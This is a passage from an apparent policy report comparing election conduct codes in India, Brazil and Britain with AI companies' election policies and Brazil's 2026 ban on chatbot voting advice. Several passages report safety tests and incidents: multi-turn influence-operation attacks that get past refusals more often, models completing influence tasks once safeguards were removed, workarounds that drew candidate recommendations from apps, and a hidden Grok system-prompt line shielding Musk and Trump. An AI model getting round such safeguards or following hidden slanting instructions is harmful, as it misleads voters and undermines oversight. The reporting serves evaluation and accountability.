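India's record is strongest on breaches that anyone can see. Officials must remove political posters from government buildings within 24 hours of an election announcement. In 2024 the Commission credited its complaints app with substantially reducing illegal hoardings, defaced property and late-night campaigning. This is its own assessment, but it is plausible because an inspector can find an illegal hoarding and take it down within an hour.

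The Commission's own documents suggest a weaker effect on speeches. In May 2023 it issued instructions about the "plummeting level of public discourse" in campaigns. A year later, after four of the seven phases of voting, it was still asking the big parties' leading speakers to correct their statements. Its sanctions may be too mild to deter politicians. Mamata Banerjee spent the day of the 2021 ban publicly protesting it, and her party won the state a few weeks later.

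Opposition parties make the more serious charge that the Commission is strict with them and lenient with the government. Their main example is Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In April 2024 the Commission took up a code complaint against Modi for the first time, as The Pioneer's *EC questions Modi, Rahul's poll conduct* reports, but it addressed the notice to the president of his party, the BJP. It handled a complaint against the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi the same way. In mid-May, while both cases were pending, the Supreme Court turned away two petitions seeking action against Modi, according to Newslaundry's *Hate speech* (2024). The Commission eventually told both parties to restrain their speakers and penalised neither leader.

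The dispute resurfaced on 18 April 2026, when Modi gave an address on the state broadcaster, Doordarshan, shortly before Tamil Nadu and West Bengal voted. Ritwik Choudhury of the legal news site Bar and Bench reported on a Supreme Court petition alleging that Modi criticised opposition parties by name. Rediff's *Did Modi violate poll code?* (2026) reports that left-wing parties complained to the Commission, whose sources told reporters that the complaint "would be examined". That same week, the Commission gave the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, 24 hours to explain derogatory remarks about Modi, according to News On AIR's *ECI issues show cause notice to Congress President Mallikarjun Kharge* (2026). The Wire's *In Letter to CEC Gyanesh Kumar, Congress Questions Notice to Kharge* describes a letter in which Congress protested that the Commission noticed slights against Modi but overlooked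 his own violations.

Congress has an interest in saying so, and the Commission has acted against the BJP many times. In 2024 it had a post by the party's Karnataka branch taken down and ordered a halt to a government WhatsApp message promoting the government's programme. Its sanctions in West Bengal in 2021 did not consistently favour one party either. Shubhadeep Choudhury of the Tribune News Service reported that one BJP leader got a 48-hour ban, twice as long as Banerjee's, while the BJP candidate Suvendu Adhikari received only a mild rebuke for saying that a vote for Banerjee would create a "mini Pakistan". The evidence fits a Commission that will punish ministers and party officials on both sides but hesitates when the complaint concerns the prime minister. That hesitation is a serious weakness because the code has a whole chapter on restraining the party in power.

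Brazil's airtime rules were limited in a different way. The electoral courts enforced the allocation of free television time in the 2018 presidential election, but dividing that time fairly had become less important because so much of the campaign took place elsewhere. Geraldo Alckmin had by far the largest share, with more than five minutes of each 12-and-a-half-minute block, but won less than 5 percent of the vote. Jair Bolsonaro had eight seconds per block, campaigned largely through social media and won the presidency. The two candidates also differed in many other ways that could have affected the result.

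### What makes broadcasting enforceable

Rules on broadcasters are easier to enforce than rules on speeches, partly because relatively few firms broadcast and each needs a licence. A station has more to lose from a suspended licence than it could gain from one slanted programme, so its lawyers check items in advance. A handful of chatbot services also reach most users, but a developer generally needs no licence to answer questions about an election, so a regulator has nothing comparable to take away. The big companies also don't control every product that other firms build on their models or on open-weight ones.

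Broadcasters also employ staff, own equipment and sell advertising in the country whose elections they cover, so a court there can send them orders and seize their money. Large AI developers have offices in some of their bigger markets, but they can serve voters in a country where they have no office, employees or bank account.

The biggest difference is that everyone receives the same television programme, while a chatbot writes a separate answer for each person. Rival parties watch a programme and complain within hours, and the regulator can replay exactly what viewers saw. A party disadvantaged by a chatbot's answer never sees it. The voter usually has no reason to complain, because someone who receives a list with a candidate missing does not know it is incomplete. India's method of clearing advertisements in advance would not work for chatbots, because an answer does not exist until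 somebody asks a question.

A regulator could not tell from a voter's screenshot whether a chatbot's answer was typical, and asking the same question once more would not settle it. If a chatbot left out a particular candidate in 5 percent of its answers, a regulator who asked once would have a 95 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the omission at least once, the regulator would need to ask about 60 times, and it would have to repeat this for other candidates, constituencies and chatbots. All four systems described here rely on complaints, but a regulator of chatbots would have to look for problems itself, as the Dutch data protection authority did.

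Chatbot conversations often leave a record, but the developer holds it, and privacy law and users' expectations limit who else may read it. A regulator also can't easily borrow Brazil's remedy, the right of reply, which works because the reply reaches roughly the same audience as the attack. The people who received a misleading answer from a chatbot are scattered among millions of users. The developer might be able to find them in its logs and send them a correction, but an outside body could not.

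A chatbot is in one respect easier to correct than a broadcast, because a developer that learns of a wrong polling date can fix it for most later users. Channel 4 could not have taken back the ice sculpture once viewers had seen it. Ofcom's rule that a constituency report must list every candidate would also suit a chatbot, because a program can check each answer against the official list.

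## How AI companies write and apply their own election policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published plans for how their AI products would handle the November 2026 US midterms. Meta's election statement covered matters such as labels on AI-generated adverts and extra security for public figures' accounts, but Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found nothing in it about safeguards for the company's chatbot, Meta AI. xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy.

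### What users may not do

OpenAI has the broadest ban. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit anyone from using its products to produce or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may ask ChatGPT to summarise polling, plan an event or help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but may not use it to generate campaign emails, texts or robocalls, or to work out which voters should get which message. Messages tailored to groups of voters break the rules even if a staff member reviews each one before sending it. Campaigns may not build public chatbots on OpenAI's models to talk to voters, and OpenAI refuses to run political adverts during this election cycle.

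Anthropic forbids people to use Claude for deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, voter fraud, interference with voting systems or misleading claims about how to vote. But it treats writing campaign material as a legitimate use, and in its own tests it marks Claude down for refusing such requests. Claude might therefore help a candidate's staff write a mass email that OpenAI would not let them write with ChatGPT.

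Google relies on a general policy for all its AI products, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). It bans misleading claims about democratic processes and undisclosed impersonation, but both bans apply only if the user intends to deceive. Google may make exceptions, such as for artistic work or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Meta's terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, according to Bernard.

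xAI's current policy appears under a new company name, SpaceXSI (2026), and contains no clause on elections, voting or campaigning. Its bans on deceptive impersonation and forged endorsements would cover some fakes of candidates. The January 2025 version, from xAI (2025), had no election clause either.

Companies whose models make pictures also need rules on images. In July 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, asked for policies covering realistic images of political events that never happened, such as supposed election fraud (*Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, 2024). Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT refused to make a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box. OpenAI announced a softer approach on 20 October 2026, and ChatGPT now answers requests for images of election interference, or images that may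 discourage voting, with a cartoon instead of a photorealistic picture. A cartoon is hard to pass off as evidence, and the rule leaves room for satire. Google has promised further limits on misleading election images. Anthropic's models do not generate images.

### What the model should do when a voter asks for a name

OpenAI (2024) reported working to ensure that ChatGPT did not recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly". In its looser 2026 statement, OpenAI says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control, and should not manipulate people or hide relevant viewpoints to nudge them in one direction. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states outright in its 2026 announcement whether its model may name a candidate when a voter asks for one.

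Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* says Gemini should offer a range of views if someone asks for its opinion without sharing their own. If someone asks for a letter explaining how lower taxes would help communities, Gemini should simply write it. Users can therefore change the neutral default, which makes voting advice hard to classify. A voter who states her politics and asks which candidate fits them has given the chatbot a perspective to work from, much as Mia Taylor did when Claude recommended Karen Bass.

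Google used to have Gemini say almost nothing about elections. *Supporting the Elections for European Parliament in 2024* announced that the company would restrict Gemini's answers to election questions "out of an abundance of caution". TechCrunch reported that Gemini gave a preset message when people asked about parties, candidates or politicians, first in the United States and then in India and other countries with upcoming elections. By June 2026, Bernard found, Gemini was answering such questions again. Google made this change itself. The original restriction may not have been entirely voluntary everywhere, since Google extended it to India days after the government there told companies to get permission before launching new AI models.

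Meta's election statement does not cover how Meta AI should respond, and xAI's policy does not cover Grok's responses. Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would readily endorse candidates, but in October the Grok app declined when researchers asked it to pick one. Without a published rule, voters cannot tell whether the difference came from a change in xAI's approach or from the wording of the question.

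### Where the companies send voters

For facts about voting, the three companies with detailed policies all rely on the same American nonprofit, Democracy Works. OpenAI feeds its data into ChatGPT. When someone asks Claude about registration, polling places or election dates, Anthropic displays a banner linking to TurboVote, the nonprofit's service for voters. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that Google would combine the nonprofit's data with information from state and local governments, in search results and in Gemini. According to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the data cover elections in communities of more than 5,000 people. Sharing a source is efficient, but an error in the data could reach users of all three companies' chatbots.

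Few other countries get anything similar. OpenAI provides live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. Anthropic promised Brazil a banner like the American one and hopes to add other countries. Google's *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* describes its links to official resources as a feature for voters generally, but the company's 2026 announcement of new voting tools concerns the United States. Elsewhere, people mostly depend on web search, which may not lead to the election authority's website.

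Even American voters often did not get an official link. In early 2026, before OpenAI had added the Democracy Works data, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested the free version of ChatGPT on questions about three states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88 percent of answers about polling places but only 34 percent of answers to other questions. The researchers found no factual errors, but 89 percent of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published the day before the midterms, reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

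### How a policy becomes behaviour

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it applies its policy. It uses training and the system prompt to keep Claude neutral, and classifiers, which are programs that categorize text, to detect signs that users are breaking the rules. A team of investigators handles coordinated abuse. The banner works independently of these measures, so a voter can see a link to the right information even if Claude's answer is out of date.

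Google uses outside raters and has staff try to provoke bad answers. Its automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and people who repeatedly break the rules may lose access to the AI products or their whole Google account. OpenAI also restricts or closes accounts. Since February 2024, it has published regular reports on influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate opinion, often through fake identities.

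Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it follows the election rules. One test consists of 300 harmful requests, such as for false information about an election, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Claude should refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. The legitimate requests matter because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on a test of harmful requests alone. In figures published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or all but one of the 600 requests.

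Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 both did worse when Anthropic simulated influence operations over several turns of conversation, responding appropriately 94 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. Someone who spreads a harmful project over several innocent-looking requests is more likely to succeed than someone who asks for everything at once.

These scores measure compliance with rules on misuse, and the bans Anthropic lists do not cover voting advice, so Claude could get a perfect score and still tell Taylor to vote for Bass.

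Anthropic also tested how often Claude searched the web for current information when asked about the midterms. The company wrote more than 200 questions, each in three versions. Opus 4.7 searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent. Searching makes an up-to-date answer possible but does not guarantee a correct one. When Claude did not search, it had to rely on its training data, which might predate the list of candidates.

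xAI's experience shows how easily a company can change its chatbot's political behaviour. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company removed it. In July xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users then complained that its answers had moved to the right, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Outsiders could trace the February change to a particular instruction only because xAI lets the public read Grok's system prompt.

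### What a score for even-handedness measures

Anthropic designed the even-handedness test that it applies to Claude. The test gives a model pairs of requests that call for the same kind of work from opposite political positions. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay arguing that a health law has helped patients, and the other for one arguing that it has harmed them. Another AI model reads both replies and judges whether they match in depth, engagement and quality. If one side gets a long defence and the other a single sentence, the model does badly on that pair. The first published version contained 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and used a version of Claude as the grader. The score is roughly the share of pairs that the grader considers even-handed.

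In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness. Anthropic had also tested other companies' models in November 2025. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, reported 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

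Anthropic's test did not rank its own model first, and the company published the prompts and method so that others could repeat or change them. But Anthropic still chose the topics, wording and grader, and it had political reasons to want a good score. In July 2025 President Trump had barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that put ideology before accuracy, and the White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of promoting liberal views. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before this pressure began, but the pressure gave it a reason to publicise the results.

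Comparing two opposing positions also suits American politics better than Dutch politics, where the chatbots' main fault was overlooking smaller parties. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides may still favour one when asked how to vote.

On 21 October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked three times per race and demanded a single name. The Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the results. When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. GPT refused 313 of 1,437 requests and Grok refused 375. Earlier models from the same two companies had scored 89 and 96 percent on Anthropic's test of balanced writing. The versions differ, but the contrast suggests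 that a good score on such a test is a poor guide to which candidate a model will choose.

The results depended heavily on the set-up. In the main experiment, the models searched the web for the candidates. When Convovo turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three requests in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had not tested ChatGPT. The researchers had used the API, which other companies use to build products on a model. Both ChatGPT and the Grok app declined to answer the same question. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian report on the study, adds that Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the apps to recommend candidates, and that their choices largely matched the earlier ones. OpenAI is right that most people use the app, but a voter might also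 use another company's product built on the same model, and that company may not have added any instructions on neutrality.

Asking people to judge the answers is an alternative to automated grading. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. These ratings measure whether voters see the models as neutral, which an AI grader cannot do. They do not prove bias, because an accurate answer can seem slanted when the facts favour one side.

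### The Munich accord of 2024

Twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's social network X, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Google's *Supporting the UK General Election in 2024* (2024) described the accord as a pledge to help stop deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video from interfering with that year's elections. The signatories promised to develop ways of labelling and detecting such material, to respond when it appeared on their services and to be open about their policies. The accord did not cover written answers from chatbots, and it contained no penalties.

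The companies adopted rules but did not always make them work. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reviewed four popular image generators, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Michigan Public reports that all four companies prohibited misleading content and that most prohibited images that could damage election integrity. The group's testers still obtained false election images in 41 percent of their attempts.

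US Senator Mark Warner asked the signatories in a letter what they had done. Google replied that it was watermarking images from Gemini and several other products, but acknowledged technical limits on labelling and detecting synthetic content. After the companies answered, Warner complained that few of them gave users a clear way to report impersonation and have it dealt with. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research institute, reviewed the accord in early 2025. It credited the companies with some useful steps but criticised the lack of a mechanism to hold them to their promises.

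Some safeguards arrived after the elections they were meant to protect. OpenAI began attaching identifying data to its images in 2024, but that data can be lost when someone takes a screenshot. The company did not announce until May 2026 that it would add Google's SynthID, a more durable invisible watermark, to images made with ChatGPT. According to Bernard, OpenAI warns that a determined person can still remove these signals.

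### What a conduct code has that these policies lack

A candidate left out of a chatbot's answers has no equivalent of Brazil's right of reply. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page offers an appeal only to people whose accounts Google has restricted. SpaceXSI gives users a button for reporting a problem and an email address. None of the five companies' election statements or usage rules gives a party the right to a decision from someone outside the company.

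Even election officials have had to rely on publicity. AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024) reports that five US states sent Musk an open letter in August 2024 asking him to fix Grok, which had given voters false information about ballot deadlines. Weatherbed reported later that month that Grok had started directing people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website. The letter worked, but X was free to ignore it, and a small-town candidate would have had much less chance of being heard.

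The companies also set no deadline for correcting wrong answers. This matters most in the last days of a campaign, when a mistake about a polling place may mislead voters before anyone has reviewed a report of it.

The penalties in AI companies' election policies apply to users. OpenAI can close the account of a campaign that sends automated messages, but if ChatGPT gives users the wrong election date, nothing in OpenAI's election policy requires the company to pay a fine or contact them. A British broadcaster that breaks election rules can be fined or lose its licence.

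A company can also change its approach during a campaign. On or around 2 February 2026, midway through a States United study, Google's AI search feature stopped writing summaries for many election questions and began showing only lists of links. Before the change, 56 percent of the feature's answers mentioned a state election website. None of the links-only answers did, although they contained more links. Google may have had good reasons, since a list of links cannot contain an invented deadline. But the feature returned to summaries on some days and then dropped them again, so two voters asking the same question in the same week could get quite different help.

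Election authorities also change rules during campaigns. India's Election Commission, for example, extended its code to retired officials in November 2026. Parties can challenge the Commission in court, but they usually can't read an AI company's new system prompt.

Outsiders who try to check compliance may break a company's rules. SpaceXSI forbids "jailbreaking" and "adversarial prompting", meaning attempts to get around a model's restrictions, unless the tester belongs to an official team or has written consent. Parikh made such attempts in experiments with the consumer apps. A company that can suspend a tester's account has some control over who examines its product.

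### The companies' case for keeping control

The companies can argue first that they act quickly. xAI removed the instruction protecting Musk and Trump as soon as users drew attention to it, whereas South Africa's courts did not settle whether one text message was lawful until eight months after the 2014 election. A wrong polling date needs to be corrected within hours, and only the developer or a firm running its model can do that. But an employee can insert an instruction in minutes, as quickly as the company can delete it, and nobody outside xAI had approved either change.

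AI companies also have expertise that election authorities generally lack. Anthropic has tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human help. With the usual safeguards, the models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though they would still have needed considerable human direction in a real operation. An outside body could have run this second test only with access to model versions that Anthropic does not offer to the public. Google's security staff track more than 270 attacker groups from over 50 countries.

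Another argument is that a company can apply one standard everywhere. Google promises to enforce its rules regardless of political viewpoint or language. A single standard could protect voters in countries where the government controls the election authority and wants chatbots to take its side. But so far, the rules that companies apply everywhere are mostly general principles and bans on misuse. The five companies offer much better practical help with voting in the United States than in most other countries, and they do not share a standard.

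Some of the companies publish test results, while the evidence on conduct codes consists largely of complaint counts and enforcement records. Anyone can download Anthropic's paired test prompts and run them on Claude. The company has also asked three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, to help review how its models handle political conversations and free expression. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*, David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, welcomed OpenAI's plan and hoped other companies would follow. Those companies don't have to, and Meta and xAI have published much less.

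OpenAI describes its limits on campaigning as a way to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, rather than as permanent rules. It also supports two election bills in Congress. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and the other would require voluntary guidelines for election offices. As Bernard points out, neither bill appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the material.

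## The rules election authorities have written for AI

Public bodies have written many rules on AI in elections, nearly all of which apply to people who use AI to campaign or to platforms that carry the content they make. India, South Korea and the European Union have such rules, but none specifies what a chatbot may answer when a voter asks whom to vote for. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, has had a rule on this since March 2026, in one paragraph of a long resolution on campaign advertising.

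### Labels, takedowns and deepfake bans

India's Election Commission has applied its existing Model Code of Conduct and the country's information technology law to AI content. During the state elections of spring 2026, parties and candidates had to label AI material as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content" and disclose its source. Platforms had three hours to act on misleading or unlawful AI content after someone flagged it. The Statesman's *ECI tightens digital poll oversight, cracks down on misleading AI content* (2026) reports that officials flagged more than 11,000 posts and web addresses between 15 March and mid-April. That figure includes ordinary breaches of the code and false claims about the voting process as well as AI content. The results included takedowns, police cases and published rebuttals.

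South Korea's parliament wrote its rule into Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. Since January 2024, the article has banned campaigning with realistic AI-generated video, images or sound in the 90 days before an election, even if the material is labelled. Outside that period, campaigners may use it with a label. The National Election Commission looks for violations, can demand removal and can refer offenders to prosecutors. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. The ban does not cover a chatbot's written recommendation to a voter, because that is not a fake recording.

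In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the main rules, rather than election authorities. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so, while national regulators supervise smaller services. A chatbot is covered by this requirement only if the Commission designates it or if it is part of a designated service, as Google's AI search summaries are. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines, which are not binding, recommend that these companies draw on official sources for AI answers about voting and warn users about errors.

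The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence how people vote. A specialised tool such as the Dutch website keus.nl might well qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot that recommends a party when asked probably would not, because its developer did not build it for that purpose. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. When they do, national market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement.

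### How Brazil's court made its rule

The TSE also began by regulating campaigners. For the 2024 municipal elections, it required labels on synthetic material, banned deepfakes of candidates and barred campaigns' chatbots from posing as the candidate. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* that these rules did not address voters who use chatbots for information. They wrote it for the Brazilian free-expression group ARTIGO 19 and two Brazilian research groups, Aláfia Lab and IRIS. An Aláfia Lab survey had found that 9.7 percent of Brazilians already got information from chatbots.

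Kassio Nunes Marques, then the court's vice-president, led the work on new rules for the general elections of October 2026. The public could comment online from 19 to 30 January, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2026). The court held a hearing on the campaign advertising rules on 4 February and received 326 contributions on them. In its submission, IRIS (2026) complained that the online form accepted comments only on what was new in the draft, so nobody could use it to propose changes to older clauses.

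The court approved the rules unanimously on 2 March. Before the vote, Nunes Marques had explained the chatbot ban in a single sentence, saying it was meant to prevent algorithmic interference in voters' decisions. That sentence appears in the official text of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), and *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports the same aim. Nunes Marques cited no study of how chatbots advise voters. Elsewhere in the speech he praised leafleting and other "real world" campaigning as immune to algorithms, which suggests a general distrust of automated influence more than a finding about any particular chatbot.

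The court based the resolution on three provisions. The Electoral Code gives it a general power to issue instructions. Article 57-J of the Elections Law lets it adapt the law's rules on online campaigning to the technology available at each election. Article 105 of the same law lets it issue instructions up to 5 March of an election year, after a public hearing. Those instructions may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not contain.

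Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser said that a resolution may fill in the practical details of a law but cannot create a new penalty, crime or unlawful act. Law professor Ana Paula de Barcellos called AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory" because Congress has not legislated on it.

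The best legal argument for the ban is that the Elections Law already forbids companies from carrying election advertising on their websites, even for free. A company's chatbot that tells people to vote for a candidate does something similar. But someone decides to send an advert to the public, whereas a chatbot gives its advice privately in answer to a question. If a judge thinks that difference matters, the ban looks like a new unlawful act, which, according to Neisser, the court is not allowed to create.

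### What article 28 forbids

The ban is paragraph 1-C of article 28 in the court's standing resolution on campaign advertising, which Resolution 23.755 amended. It applies to "application providers" that offer AI systems or equivalent technology, and it has four parts. Even if the user asks, these companies may not:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties;
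- give opinions, indicate a preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, whether directly or indirectly;
- create or alter sexual or nude images of a candidate;
- produce election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

An application provider is a company that offers a service over the internet. The ban therefore covers both OpenAI and a newspaper that runs a chatbot on OpenAI's model, but probably not a developer that only publishes the files of an open-weight model. It does not exempt small companies. It also applies regardless of intent, unlike Google's own rule against misleading election claims.

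It is less clear when the ban applies. The paragraph contains no dates, and the resolution took effect on publication. But another article lists the rules that also apply before the official campaign begins in mid-August, and article 28 is not on the list. A company could argue that its chatbot was allowed to recommend candidates until mid-August. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), which tested chatbots in May, treated the rule as already in force.

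João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the same institute, told Courthouse News that companies might have to make structural changes to their AI systems because it would be hard to create a separate version of a model just for the election. He probably overstates the difficulty, since Google limited Gemini country by country in 2024, though that doesn't establish how well such limits work.

Boselli and colleagues, whose organisations had been among those calling for rules on AI providers, welcomed the ban. They were mainly worried about chatbots that invent or repeat false claims about candidates in private answers that nobody else can check. A ban on recommendations does little about that, because a chatbot could comply fully with paragraph 1-C and still give the wrong election date or list a candidate who does not exist.

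IRIS had proposed rules that addressed the problem more directly. They would have required AI services to show the electoral courts' website when answering questions about voting, link to the official pages of candidates and parties, and disclose their sources. Resolution 23.755 includes none of these requirements. The court banned advice that some voters want and left out the official links that would help nearly everyone who asks about an election.

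### Polls, manifestos and quizzes

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot to list the presidential candidates in order of their standing in the latest poll. Read literally, the paragraph forbids this, because it bans ranking and makes no exception for rankings that someone else produced. Yet news sites publish such lists every week. Judges who go by the court's stated aim could allow the list, since a chatbot that repeats a pollster's figures and names the pollster adds no preference of its own. A cautious developer would have the chatbot list the candidates alphabetically, with their percentages beside their names.

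Even an alphabetical list could violate the ban if it left out minor candidates, because the ban also covers indirect disfavouring. The word "prioritise" is also hard to interpret. The official text refers to prioritising candidates, but Boselli and colleagues and Courthouse News both describe a ban on prioritising information about candidates. On that broader reading, a chatbot that searched the web and found far more about one candidate than another could break the rule by summarising what it found.

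A comparison of manifestos is easier to defend. If a voter asks what two candidates propose on crime, the chatbot can report both programmes without ranking anyone, as Germany's Wahl.Chat did. If the voter then asks whose plan is more realistic and the chatbot names one, it breaks the rule, because that is an opinion. An answer that gives six points to one candidate and two to the other because one manifesto is longer falls between these cases. Brazil's court has set no test comparable to Ofcom's "due weight" for when uneven treatment becomes favouritism.

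South Korea has a more precise rule for a similar problem. Article 108-3 of its election law allows news organisations and many civic groups to publish comparisons of candidates' pledges but forbids them to score or rank the candidates. A similar sentence in the Brazilian resolution would have settled whether manifesto comparisons are allowed.

A chatbot breaks the rule most clearly when it runs a quiz that matches a voter's views to parties. A voter who gives an opinion on 30 statements and asks which party agrees most will get a ranking, and the voter's request is no defence. Mia Taylor's conversation with Claude would have broken the rule in Brazil for the same reason. But voters can get close to a recommendation by asking only factual questions. Someone who asks which candidates oppose a particular tax, and then which of those support a particular road, may end up with one name.

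It is unclear whether the ban also covers traditional voting advice applications, which calculate agreement with a fixed formula, because paragraph 1-C does not define "equivalent technology". If it does cover them, the court has banned the kind of tool that the Dutch data protection authority compared chatbots against. If it does not, a website is allowed to show a voter which party is the closest match, but a chatbot that does the same arithmetic is not. That distinction is defensible, because anyone can check a fixed formula and it gives the same result every time, but Nunes Marques did not make this argument when he presented the resolution.

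An order that the TSE (2026) issued in July gives companies a little guidance by requiring them to describe their safeguards against chatbots that give opinions, comment, favour candidates or recommend a vote. It is unclear whether this covers all comments on candidates or only those that favour one of them. The order does not mention ranking, but it cannot narrow the resolution, so a company that built only the listed safeguards could still break the resolution's ban on ranking.

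### What a violation can cost

Paragraph 1-C sets no penalty. An older paragraph of article 28 sets a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais, or more if the spending was higher, for breaches of the article. But that fine applies only to the user responsible for the content and to any candidate who knowingly benefited. A developer whose chatbot recommends a candidate without a campaign's involvement is neither of these, and it would make no sense to fine the voter who asked the question.

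A court can still order a company to stop and set a daily fine for disobedience. This happened to Meta in 2026, in a case about how it treated the two sides in the second round of voting. One of the court's 17 instructions was that the Meta AI chatbot must apply the same criterion to both candidates. In the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the judge in charge of the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, proposed a fine of 7.5 million reais (three days at 500,000 and six at 1 million) because Meta had complied late, only in part and without enough transparency. He relied on the platforms' general duty to protect the election, in article 9-D, and on the civil procedure code.

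The fine was for disobeying the court's orders, and Bellizze found no proof that Meta had meant to help either side. Under this approach, a company whose chatbot had recommended candidates for weeks could avoid a fine by stopping as soon as a court told it to. A developer therefore has much less reason to act in advance than a British broadcaster, which Ofcom can fine for the original breach.

Another possible route is article 9-E, which makes companies jointly liable if they fail to immediately take down certain material during the election period, including synthetic content that violates the resolution's bans. But the article refers to publishing and sharing, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot does either when it answers one person.

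### The blackout and the burden of proof

From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends, article 9-B of the resolution also forbids anyone to publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made material that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. Nunes Marques wanted the ban to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment of the election. The platform or a court must have offending material removed at once.

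Boselli and colleagues suggest the court had in mind a 2025 incident in Buenos Aires. Hours before a city election, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that a candidate from his own party had withdrawn and urging people to vote for an opponent. The blackout bans publishing such a video so close to a vote, but a chatbot may still generate one for a user who keeps it private.

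The same critics doubt that the blackout adds much, because the 2024 rules already ban deepfakes that help or harm a candidate at any time. Brazil's electoral courts disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Some include any synthetic image or voice of a person, while others include only those that seem authentic. The blackout largely repeats the existing ban if the broad definition applies, but if the narrow one does, it also stops harmless labelled material, such as an obvious cartoon of a candidate. Boselli and colleagues think the court probably wanted to stop all synthetic material for those few days, but they find the wording unclear.

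They make a more serious objection to article 9-I, which deals with evidence. Normally the person who complains about a video has to prove that it is fake. Under the new article, a judge may reverse this if the technical difficulty would make proof excessively burdensome, but must give reasons. The accused then has to show how and at what stages AI was used, and that the information is true.

Boselli and colleagues warn that a campaign could use this against genuine material. Someone who filmed a real event on a phone may be unable to prove that no AI was involved, and someone who shared a clip will not know how it was made. Informal editing leaves no technical log, and automatic detectors make many mistakes. The requirement for written reasons offers some protection, but a candidate still loses time defending an authentic video in the last week of a campaign.

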